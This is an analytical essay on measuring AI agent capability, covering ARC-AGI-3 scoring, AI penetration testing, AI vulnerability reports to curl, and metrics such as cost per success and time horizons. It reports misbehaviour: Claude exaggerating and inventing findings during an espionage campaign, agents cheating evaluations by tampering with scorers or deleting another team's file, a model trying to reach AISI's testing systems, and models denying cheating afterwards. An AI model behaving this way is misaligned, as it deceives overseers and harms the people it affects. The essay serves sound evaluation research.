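Moves in the game count as actions. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains that restarting a level also counts, but thinking and using tools don't. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes an extra experiment in which the model could run its own code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote programs that modelled the guards' movements and searched for a route. An agent can make thousands of mistakes in such a simulation without losing any points, so the test penalises trial and error only in the game itself.

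### Why the foundation counts actions

Chollet's paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. Chollet argues that skill alone is a poor measure because developers can increase it with built-in knowledge or huge amounts of training data. For example, a chess program can win by examining millions of positions, but that isn't evidence that it could quickly learn another game.

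*ARC-AGI-3* applies this definition to actions. It considers a system that "blindly tries many options" less intelligent than one that soon understands the game and makes a plan. The test is therefore not meant to reward success that takes a large number of moves. The paper also notes that taking fewer actions reduces exposure to danger, and that actions can be used to measure both people and machines. The foundation squared the ratio because an agent that needed twice as many moves as a person would otherwise still get half marks.

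The worry about brute force had some basis. In a preview contest in the summer of 2025, the two best entries explored as many actions as they could to find a winning combination. Random play also beats the first level of one public game, ls20, once in 355 tries. At that rate, a random player would have a 94% chance of winning at least once in 1,000 independent tries.

### The objection

It is hard to tell from a score of 11% or 14% what an agent can achieve. An agent could get such a score by finishing every game slowly or by rarely getting past the second level. The forum user momom2 complains that the squared penalty and the extra weight on later levels make the score most informative near human performance. Below that, large differences in efficiency change the score by only a few points. For example, an agent that cuts its actions from five times the human number to three times gains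 only 7 points.

ARC Prize replies that a score based only on completion would not show how efficiently an agent had learned to finish a game. It adds that most benchmarks measure efficiency by computing cost, whereas this one measures it by how much experience an agent needs. The technical paper acknowledges that specially built scaffolds can be economically valuable even if they are not progress towards general intelligence. Their developers can report results on a separate leaderboard.

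This is a good reason to measure efficiency, but not to publish only a score that combines efficiency with completion. *Tycho* (2026), a study of agents built for these games, reports completed levels and action counts alongside the official score, which it finds "only partially reflects" what the agents did. It compares agents with people by levels completed and uses action counts only to break ties. By that rule, the slow agent that finishes every game would rank above the efficient one that gets stuck.

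Which ranking is more useful depends on how much time and material each action uses. Under the official formula, an agent that doubles its number of actions loses three quarters of its points. That is far too harsh for an agent repairing a test copy of a program, where a failed change wastes a few seconds. It might be about right for an agent planning laboratory experiments that each take a week and use up a rare sample.

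### From under 1% to 100%

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% on the private games, the highest of the four models in the technical paper. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.2% for that model.

OpenAI objected to the test set-up later that month in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company explained that the standard scaffold threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest part of the record when the record grew too long, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game repeatedly. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise long records, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48%.

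The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepted general-purpose settings available to all customers as fair, but not scaffolds designed for the benchmark. ARC Prize now reports results for two set-ups. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's reasoning and condenses long records, using features from the model's developer.

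| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard set-up | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Results* reports the 100%, and Faisal notes in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) that it required the adapter. GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score comes from ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

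The choice of set-up mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With the adapter and reasoning set to "none", GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7%, 34 points more than with maximum reasoning on the standard set-up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns against the popular comparison between GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two models used different set-ups. On the standard set-up, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase for two months.

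Smaller systems have also done well when their developers built them for these games. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 contest with 72.56%. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes another entry, which ran an open-weight model on a single graphics card for nine hours and scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. Its agents did plenty of trial and error, testing ideas with short series of moves, but they kept files of the rules they had confirmed and the ideas they had ruled out to avoid repeating the same failures.

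The efficiency penalty hardly affects the best models any more. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more actions than people even after it learned to finish the games. It now says this is still true of brute-force methods, but leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game.

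### How much the rule hid at launch

There are no published completion rates for the launch models on the private games. According to the Stanford AIMS Lab, ARC Prize releases per-game results only for the public set and gives a single overall score for each private set.

The cut-off at five times the human number does, however, limit how many levels an agent with a given score can have completed. Every completed level earns at least 4%, so an agent that finished all the games at the slowest permitted pace would score 4%. Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, an eighth of that, so it can have completed at most an eighth of the levels, counting later levels more heavily. In six-level games, this is slightly less than finishing the first two levels of each. The limit would be looser if the launch scores used the original human baseline, which was the second-best player instead of the median. ARC Prize changed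 the baseline in April because one lucky player could make the standard too strict.

So the penalty can't have hidden a model that was already finishing most of the games within the cut-off. But the cut-off itself may have hidden some ability. The technical paper calls its effect on scores negligible, because a level that takes more than five times the human number of actions would earn less than 4% anyway. That reasoning leaves out the later levels, which an agent can't reach once the test has stopped it. Suppose an agent needs ten times as many actions as a person on the first of six levels, learns the rules, and then plays the rest as efficiently as a person. It would score about 95% without the cut-off but zero with it.

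The models of spring 2026 probably did not play like that. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recordings of the two models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Their most common problem was noticing what a key did without working out how this helped them win. In the paint game, Opus 4.7 knew by its sixth move that one key turned the bucket and another dipped it, but it never combined the two to copy the pattern. In another game, it won the first level in 37 actions with a mistaken idea of what clicking did, then failed the second because it held on to that idea. More moves might not have helped much. Counting the first level as a success would have overstated what the model had learned.

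The best evidence on completion rates comes from the public games. The company Symbolica (2026) gave Opus 4.6 a scaffold in which one agent directs several others. This system completed 113 of 182 levels (62%) and 7 of 25 games (28%), but its official-style score was 36%. The gap between 62% and 36% comes partly from the efficiency penalty and partly from the extra weight on later levels.

The scaffold made a much bigger difference. Opus 4.6 scored about 0.25% without it on the same public games and under the same formula. But the 36% is unverified, and a scaffold that works on some games may fail on others. In the foundation's trials, a scaffold from Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one public game but left it at 0% on another.

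## Security findings in live systems and the cost of checking them

In ARC-AGI-3, an agent loses points for every wasted move. When an agent looks for security flaws in real software or on a real network, a wasted move usually uses only a little computing. False findings are a bigger problem, because someone has to check them. An agent that submits a hundred findings, ten of them real, may be very useful to someone who can check a finding in a minute, but not to someone who needs a day for each.

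### ARTEMIS and ten professionals

Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses they find. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) compares ten of these professionals with several AI agents on a university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. The researchers built one of the agents, ARTEMIS. Its supervising model gives tasks to other models, and a separate component checks that each finding is relevant and reproducible before submitting it.

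They tested two versions. One used only GPT-5, and the other used a mixture of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Both ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten counted, to match the time the professionals had. Each participant's score was the sum of the points for its findings:

score = sum of (technical complexity + severity)

A flaw earned 8 points for severity if it was critical, 5 if high, 3 if medium, 2 if low and 1 if informational. Complexity points depended on how hard the flaw was to detect and exploit. Participants who confirmed a flaw without exploiting it got none of the points available for the difficulty of exploiting it, and also had a fifth of that number deducted from their score.

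| Rank | Participant | Findings submitted | Share valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS with mixed models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| 3 | Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| 11 | OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |

The mixed version of ARTEMIS placed second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Lin and colleagues say in their summary that "certain" versions cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional, but the $18 figure is for the GPT-5 version, which placed seventh. The mixed version cost $59 an hour, almost as much as a professional. Over ten hours, each valid finding cost roughly $66 for the mixed version, $30 for the GPT-5 version and $87 for the average professional.

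These costs cover only model use. A researcher watched the agents at all times, ready to stop them, and a member of the university's IT department monitored the network. At $60 an hour, a single observer would have more than quadrupled the hourly cost of the GPT-5 version. The researchers and IT staff also had to assess everything the participants submitted.

The professionals submitted 71 findings, two of which were invalid. The two versions of ARTEMIS submitted 22, seven of which were invalid even though ARTEMIS had already checked them. The scoring formula deducts nothing for an invalid finding. If it had deducted three points for each, the same number a medium flaw earns for severity, the mixed version would have dropped to third place. The GPT-5 version would have dropped from seventh to tenth and beaten two professionals instead of five. Whether three points is a fair penalty depends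 on how long the IT staff need to recognise a false alarm.

In one false alarm, ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with a default password, but the server had only sent it back to the login page. A person looking at the screen would have noticed this immediately, but ARTEMIS could not use graphical interfaces. For the same reason, it missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten professionals found. It reported minor configuration mistakes in the same system and moved on.

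In another case, working without a screen helped ARTEMIS get into an old server whose web page modern browsers would not load. The professionals gave up on that server. ARTEMIS could also follow several leads at once by running up to eight models in parallel, while one professional noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it.

Persistence made a large difference on this network. Codex ended its own run in under 20 minutes, and CyAgent, an existing research agent, in just under two hours. With GPT-5, ARTEMIS scored 53.2 and CyAgent 19.4. On Cybench's short capture-the-flag tasks, they solved 48.6% and 45.9% with the same model. Lin and colleagues attribute that difference to chance, so the short tasks alone would have suggested that the scaffold hardly mattered.

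When the researchers gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once. But runs with more submissions were less likely to find the flaw in the hint, probably because ARTEMIS moved on once it had found something else to report.

Ten professionals and one run of each version are too few for firm conclusions about who is better. Most penetration tests also last one or two weeks, which would give people more time to build on what they find. As in AISI's simulated networks, nobody was really defending the system. The IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked.

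### False reports to the curl project

The university had agreed to receive ARTEMIS's findings and had people ready to check them. Open-source projects such as curl often receive findings from strangers. Curl transfers data over the internet and runs on billions of devices. Daniel Stenberg founded it almost thirty years ago and still leads its development. In 2019 curl started a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit).

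By July 2025 the project had paid more than $90,000 for 81 genuine vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). It had received about two reports per week that year, but only 5% were genuine. About 20% were what Stenberg calls "AI slop". A typical one describes a crash that never happened in a function that doesn't exist.

Three or four members of curl's security team examined each report, and each spent between 30 minutes and three hours on it, for a total of 1.5 to 12 hours. With one genuine vulnerability in every 20 reports, the team would have spent roughly 30 to 240 hours reviewing reports for each genuine vulnerability. The upper figure assumes that every report took as long as the worst ones. Some of Stenberg's colleagues had only about three hours a week for curl, so one false report could use up their time for the week.

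LWN, a news site about Linux and open-source software, recounts how Stenberg tried several ways to discourage such reports. A form that asked reporters whether they had used AI worked for three or four reports, then people stopped admitting it. Banned reporters could open new accounts the next day. Shaming them publicly helped somewhat, but not enough. The bug bounty ended on 1 February 2026.

### Better reports and more work

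The false reports soon became rare. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg wrote that slop had stopped being a problem in March and that 15 to 16% of reports were now genuine vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as before the flood. Many of the others described real bugs that were not security problems. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the Linux kernel, noticed the same change at about the same time (quoted in Willison, 2026). Since the change also happened at other projects, better models probably explain more of it than curl's decision to stop paying.

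Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that curl was receiving more than one report a day by May. If about 15% were genuine, curl was learning of roughly one vulnerability a week, up from one every ten weeks in early 2025. Stenberg was spending almost every working day on the reports. About ten a day arrived in one week of October, according to his weekly email of 24 October.

Accurate reports can take longer to check than false ones. In slides for a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (October 2026), Stenberg describes the reports as "easy to generate, hard to process" and says each takes hours to days. A maintainer can quickly see that a function doesn't exist, but needs longer to work out whether a real bug could harm anyone. AI models are still bad at judging this, as Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026), and so are human reporters. Stenberg adds that the reports are usually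 correct and now often include good demonstrations of the problem, but are far too long.

A November scan of curl shows how much the score depends on this judgement. The project had signed up for an Anthropic service that searches open-source projects for vulnerabilities. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) reports how the maintainers assessed the 45 supposed vulnerabilities the service sent them.

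| Maintainers' verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the scanner's findings, 91% identified a real problem and 11% identified a vulnerability. The second figure is lower partly because curl recently became stricter about what it calls a vulnerability. In the completely wrong finding, the scanner had confused the correct behaviour with the faulty one, and applying its suggested change without checking it would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

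Earlier in the year, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had also overstated its findings. It reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, but the security team spent several hours checking them and agreed with only one (Stenberg, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, 2026).

Even the correct findings were mostly minor. All five vulnerabilities from the November scan were low-severity, and no user had ever run into many of the bugs. In May, Stenberg noted that curl had not published a high-severity vulnerability since October 2023. The project stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July 2026. No emergency arose, and Stenberg's *What the bliss taught us* (2026) calls the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Stenberg couldn't yet know whether attackers had benefited, but considered it unlikely.

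### A spying campaign run through Claude

Attackers who use AI agents also have to deal with false results. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group was using Claude to break into organisations and steal information, a campaign it attributes to the Chinese state. According to *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

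Claude often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The group therefore had to check all of Claude's results, which Anthropic calls "an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks".

The obstacle may not have been large. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. Some false results are also easy to detect. An invented password, for example, fails as soon as somebody tries it. But Anthropic does not report how many results were false or how much time the group lost to them.

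If "a handful" means five, the group got into about one in six of its targets. That is a low success rate for a penetration tester hired to test one particular network, but it may be enough for a spy who can choose among thirty. The true number could be higher, because Anthropic counts only the intrusions it could confirm. All the figures come from Anthropic, which could see what the group did with Claude but not elsewhere.

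That was more than a year ago, and curl's experience suggests that newer models invent findings less often. If so, attackers now need to do less checking than this group did.

### Who pays for the checking

The curl bounty paid an average of about $1,100 per genuine vulnerability. Stenberg has pointed out that asking a language model for something to report costs almost nothing. If each report costs its sender a dollar, sending them is profitable as long as more than one in 1,100 earns an average reward. At 1.5 hours per report, the maintainers would need 1,650 hours to check 1,100 reports. An agent that is nearly always wrong can therefore make money for the person who runs it while seriously harming the project.

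In the October slides, Stenberg quotes an example from the security company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour per finding, checking them all would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. The company sells security products, so it has an interest in making cheap scans look expensive, and a sensible team would probably start with the most serious findings. A business that scans its own software pays for both the scan and the checking and can stop when the results are no longer worth the effort, but a project that receives reports from strangers cannot control how many scans they run.

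The same kind of tool can be welcome when its owner does much of the checking. Over about a year, engineers at the company Aisle used AI to find 35 vulnerabilities that curl later published, more than any other group or person had found. In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) has only praise for the company and credits the "team of skilled humans" behind its findings. Aisle's employees have also written several dozen changes to curl. Stenberg does not report how many false findings Aisle threw out first. Its agents may have been as sloppy as anyone else's, but Aisle's engineers would have spent the time weeding out those errors instead of curl's maintainers.

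| Use of AI | Who checked the results | Did the side running the AI bear the cost? |
|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | Researchers and university IT staff | Partly |
| Reports to curl from strangers | curl's maintainers | Mostly not |
| Anthropic's scan of curl | curl's maintainers | Mostly not, though curl had asked for the scan |
| Aisle's work on curl | Aisle's engineers, then curl's maintainers | To a large extent |
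| Spying campaign | The attackers | Yes |

A score that counts only valid findings comes closest to measuring an agent's value when checking takes little effort or someone else does it. Such a score may be a fair guide to the danger from an attacker who can quickly test each finding. For a maintainer, the share of findings that are valid and the time needed to check each one matter just as much. An agent that is right 5% of the time could be dangerous in a spy's hands but more trouble than it is worth to the people defending the same software.

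Maintainers can't simply refuse the reports. If the curl project doesn't register a genuine vulnerability, the reporter can appeal and somebody else will register it, as Stenberg explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026). Since 26 October 2026 the project has therefore asked people to report vulnerabilities of low and medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess them. Stenberg hopes that more people will share the work, though he doesn't expect each report to take less of it. Public reporting also gives attackers a little more time to exploit these flaws before users receive a fix.

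## Measures of effective capability

The curl maintainers and the group that used Claude to spy would value the same inaccurate agent very differently, because checking a result takes them different amounts of effort. Evaluators have published several measures that account for such circumstances. Two hypothetical agents show how much these measures can differ. Agent A succeeds in 60% of its attempts at a task, at $40 per attempt, while Agent B succeeds in 6%, at $1 per attempt.

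A is the better choice for anyone who gets only one attempt. With fifty attempts, B has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and the fifty together cost only $10 more than a single attempt by A. This calculation, like the others for these agents, assumes that attempts are independent.

### Success as a curve over budget

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting how often a model succeeds across a wide range of budgets. METR explains in its July 2026 catalogue of capability measures that a single figure is enough if the score stops rising at a fairly low budget. If the score is still rising, the figure depends on the budget at which the tester stopped.

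The table shows each agent's chance of at least one success, first with free checking and then with a person spending $5 to check each result.

| Total budget | A, free checks | B, free checks | A, $5 checks | B, $5 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0% | 46% | 0% | 6% |
| $45 | 60% | 94% | 60% | 35% |
| $90 | 84% | over 99% | 84% | 60% |
| $300 | over 99% | nearly 100% | over 99% | 95% |

When checks are free, B is ahead at every budget. When each check costs $5, A is ahead at budgets of $45 or more, but a $10 budget covers one attempt by B and none by A. A test at a single budget would not show this change in ranking.

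To draw such a curve, testers have to let attempts run up to the highest budget and count all the costs, including the cost of any experiments the agent runs. A curve for one kind of work may be a poor guide to another. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) compared security agents at fixed cost levels on both attack challenges and investigations of past attacks. They report that success in the investigations depended more on disciplined use of tools than on how much reasoning the agents' budgets allowed.

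METR's expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which an agent still does at least as well as a person with the same budget. If the budget is measured in time, the horizon in METR's 2024 comparison with human experts was somewhere between two hours, when the agents were far ahead, and eight hours, when the experts were narrowly ahead. The measure requires testing both people and agents at several budgets. METR notes that it is unstable when their curves of performance against budget have similar slopes, and that the curves don't cross if agents do better at every budget.

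### Cost per success

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes reporting cost per success alongside the success rate. For a single task, it is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate:

A: $40 / 0.60 ≈ $67

B: $1 / 0.06 ≈ $17

On one of Irregular's cyber challenges, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of its attempts, at an average cost of $3.81 per attempt, or $224 per success. On a harder one, it succeeded in 4.16% of attempts, at an average of $40.18 per attempt, or $965 per success. The average successful attempt on the harder challenge cost only $7.15, because an attempt stops when it succeeds, while failed ones often continue to the limit. Counting only the successful attempts would therefore understate the cost per success by a factor of 135.

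Irregular argues that testers should treat a challenge as practically solved if each success costs a manageable amount, even if successes are rare. This is convincing when the attacker can try many targets and loses nothing by failing. Irregular excludes cases where a failed attempt alerts the defenders or closes off the route. In those cases, the chance of success in the first few attempts matters more, which favours A.

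The $17 figure is an average, so somebody with exactly that much to spend on B has about a 65% chance of success. A 95% chance requires $49. Cost per success is very imprecise when successes are rare. If Irregular's 4.16% came from one success in 24 attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 21%, and the true cost per success from about $190 to $38,000.

Cost per success can't be calculated when every attempt fails. Irregular recommends that testers then state how much they spent before giving up, since a task still unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2. Even a hundred failures at $1 each can't rule out a success rate of just under 3%, or about $34 per success.

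### Adding the cost of checking

If somebody has to spend $5 checking each result, the ranking of the two agents reverses:

A: ($40 + $5) / 0.60 = $75

B: ($1 + $5) / 0.06 = $100

The agents cost the same per success when checking a result costs about $3.33. If checking costs more than that, B's low price no longer makes up for its errors. B's $100 per success includes about $83 for checking nearly 17 results, at about $5 each, to find one good one.

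The share of findings that are valid, which Lin and colleagues reported for ARTEMIS and Stenberg reported for curl, directly measures the burden of checking findings. Dividing the time needed to check one finding by this share gives the checking time per valid finding. However, the share does not measure how many flaws an agent finds or how serious they are. An agent that reports ten dangerous flaws and 90 false ones scores 10%, far below the 100% scored by an agent that correctly reports a single trivial flaw.

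A buyer may also be able to hire a person. Erol and colleagues (2025) propose a measure called "cost-of-pass", which METR describes. It uses the same formula as Irregular but compares each model with a qualified expert and takes the cheaper option for each task. If an expert would reliably do the job for $90 and each check cost $5, A would still be worth using but B would not. METR also mentions GDPval, a benchmark of professional work whose cost measures include expert review and the time people spend redoing a model's work. Such measures are closer to what a company pays, but they require data on human work that most agent tests don't collect.

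### The cheapest point to stop

Cost per success also depends on how much each attempt may spend. Suppose an agent succeeds in 2% of attempts capped at $0.50, 6% capped at $1 and 9% capped at $3. If every attempt spends its full allowance, a success costs an average of $25 with the $0.50 cap, about $17 with the $1 cap and about $33 with the $3 cap. The $1 cap is therefore the cheapest of the three per success.

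AISI recommends finding this lowest point by calculating cost per success at several caps. On difficult challenges, the curves AISI and Irregular measured fell and then rose. Knowing the lowest point helps a tester avoid paying for unproductive tokens and gives a fairer estimate of what a success would cost someone who chose the cap well.

This measure is less useful for finding the most an agent can do. Some tasks are only solved late in an attempt, so repeating short attempts under a low cap will never solve them. If a tester calculates the lowest point for a whole set of tasks, the easier ones may determine it, and the result may not show that other tasks need longer attempts.

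### One success or success every time

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and it does not account for what the attempts cost. With five attempts each, A scores 99% and B scores 27%, but A's attempts cost $200 in total and B's cost $5. A reader who saw only the pass@5 scores would not know why someone might prefer B.

The chance that all five attempts succeed is about 8% for agent A and less than one in a million for agent B. Neither agent should handle customers' refunds unsupervised. Testers who publish both measures show whether an agent can do the job every time or only succeeds occasionally by luck. Neither measure includes the effort of checking the agent's work or the damage done by a failure.

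Like any average rate, cost per success doesn't show how successes are spread across tasks. If B averaged 6% over a hundred tasks, a success would cost $17 whether B had a small chance at every task or could only solve the same six.

McFadyen and colleagues distinguish these cases by reporting reach and reliability separately. A task counts as within an agent's reach if the agent succeeds at least twice in five attempts. If each agent's chance of success were the same on every task, A would meet this threshold on 91% of tasks and B on only 3%. The measure therefore requires repeated attempts at every task, and a strict threshold misses much of what a cheap, unreliable agent could do with fifty attempts.

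According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who could repeat the attempts and recognise a success would probably gain most on the tasks with mixed results, but GPT-5's average success rate doesn't show how many of these tasks there were.

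### Time horizons

A time horizon measures an agent by the difficulty of the tasks it can do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on a set of tasks and then tested how often agents succeeded on them. METR fits a curve that can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, b determines how steeply success falls on longer tasks, and h is the time horizon, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent can work alone for two hours. METR reports that agents typically finish the tasks they solve several times faster than people do.

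Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. A sloppy agent therefore gets full credit on this measure if it repairs its errors within an attempt. It gets no credit for being inexpensive to restart, because METR runs each task six times and uses the share of attempts that succeed.

If the task in the example takes a person eight hours and b is 1, A has a time horizon of 12 hours and B has one of about half an hour. B's time horizon would badly understate what it can do for anyone who can check results reliably and for free, since fifty attempts at this eight-hour task cost $50 and have a 95% chance of at least one success.

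Tests that set the token limit too low also underestimate time horizons, as AISI warns. Its own estimates for cyber tasks increased meaningfully when it raised the limit. METR checks whether each model had enough tokens before it publishes a result.

METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), estimated time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The estimates were doubling about every 3.6 months. METR needed the new tasks because its older collection could not give reliable estimates above 16 hours.

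Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also covers work that is harder to score. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A 27-hour horizon is therefore weak evidence that a model can do a day of work whose results are hard to check.

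The time-horizon scale is uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take them about two minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

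The human times are uncertain too, partly because some tasks have few successful human attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A ten-hour horizon could then be anything from about four to 23 hours. The doubling time is much more dependable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested.

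Work inside companies seems to be harder than the tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) reported that benchmark time horizons at 80% success were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are doubtful because the benchmark horizons were estimated from a different combined score, not measured directly by METR. But METR also describes its tasks as much cleaner than most jobs. It compares them to work for a new hire who doesn't know the project, and warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do a professional's day of work.

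### When a success is a cheat

All these measures start by counting successes, but agents sometimes succeed by cheating. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) list cases in which agents found answers in online blogs, read later versions of the code they were supposed to repair, or changed the scoring program to report success. They argue that testers should systematically examine the full record of what an agent received, did and produced.

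Cheating distorts a sloppy agent's results more than a reliable one's. Suppose the transcripts show that three of every hundred attempts by each agent passed by cheating. Excluding those passes lowers the success rate of A, the reliable agent, from 60% to 57% and raises its cost per success from $67 to $70. The success rate of B, the sloppy agent, falls from 6% to 3%, and its cost per success doubles from $17 to $33.

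Gray Swan, an AI security company, published cheating rates for 20 models in December 2026. It used 25 scenarios and counted both crossing a boundary and tampering with the scorer as cheating. In one example, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

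Testers can't subtract these rates from a model's score on another benchmark, because benchmarks offer different opportunities to cheat. But the rates vary enough that two models with the same outcome score may deserve very different amounts of trust.

Persistence can make cheating worse. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a model working on a cyber task that a set-up mistake had made impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually set off a security alert by running code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing systems. Every model AISI examined for cheating tried to cheat in some of its attempts.

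Asking models afterwards whether they cheated is unreliable, because they did not consistently admit to the attempts and described them as wrong less than half the time. AISI uses another language model to look for cheating, and people review the transcripts behind its published capability results. It knows of no successful cheating that has inflated those results. The US standards institute NIST also had people confirm each successful cheat it reported, but acknowledges that its automatic tool may have missed some.

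*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) relies less on human or AI judges because it contains deliberate loopholes and records when an agent uses them. This catches those cheats reliably, but an agent may also find a loophole that nobody planted.

### When a failure is a broken tool

Transcripts can also show that a test scored an agent too low. Kirgis and colleagues cite studies in which tool errors accounted for more than half of the failures on some tests. A scoring bug in one METR task collection led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some models also refuse tasks, and a test of ability may record a refusal as a failure.

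Kirgis and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline, a customer-service benchmark on which errors and ambiguities in the tasks had led testers to understate agents' pass^5 by nearly 50%. Pass^5 is especially sensitive to such faults because one failed attempt makes the whole set of five count as a failure. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time has a 77% chance of five successes in a row. If faults in the test invalidate one attempt in ten at random, that chance falls to 46%.

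Very different failures also get the same score. A coding agent that makes a small syntax error gets the same zero as one that deletes a whole branch of a project. An agent can even do something harmful on the way to a correct result, without the result showing it. So the objection that only outcomes matter holds only if the test counts all the damage as part of the outcome.

Better tests would prevent some of these problems, but Kirgis and colleagues argue that designers can't anticipate every loophole. They accept that transcript analysis also produces errors. Their strongest practical argument is that analysing existing transcripts costs far less than running more tests.

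### Whether large budgets are worth it

High-budget tests are expensive mainly because they need many attempts. AISI's cyber attempts with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 each on average, so at that rate ten attempts at each of a hundred tasks would cost about $10,000 per model. A government institute can afford that for a few important models, but a small company choosing an office assistant probably can't justify it.

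Irregular's *Science Policy Forum Paper* gives sensible conditions for requiring a test with a large token budget. The test should provide meaningful information about the risk, no less burdensome test should work equally well, and the information should be worth the cost. The first version of Mythos Preview was still making progress on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens, so a larger budget could have revealed more. On AISI's six longest narrow tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded every time with 2.5 million tokens, so a larger budget would have wasted money.

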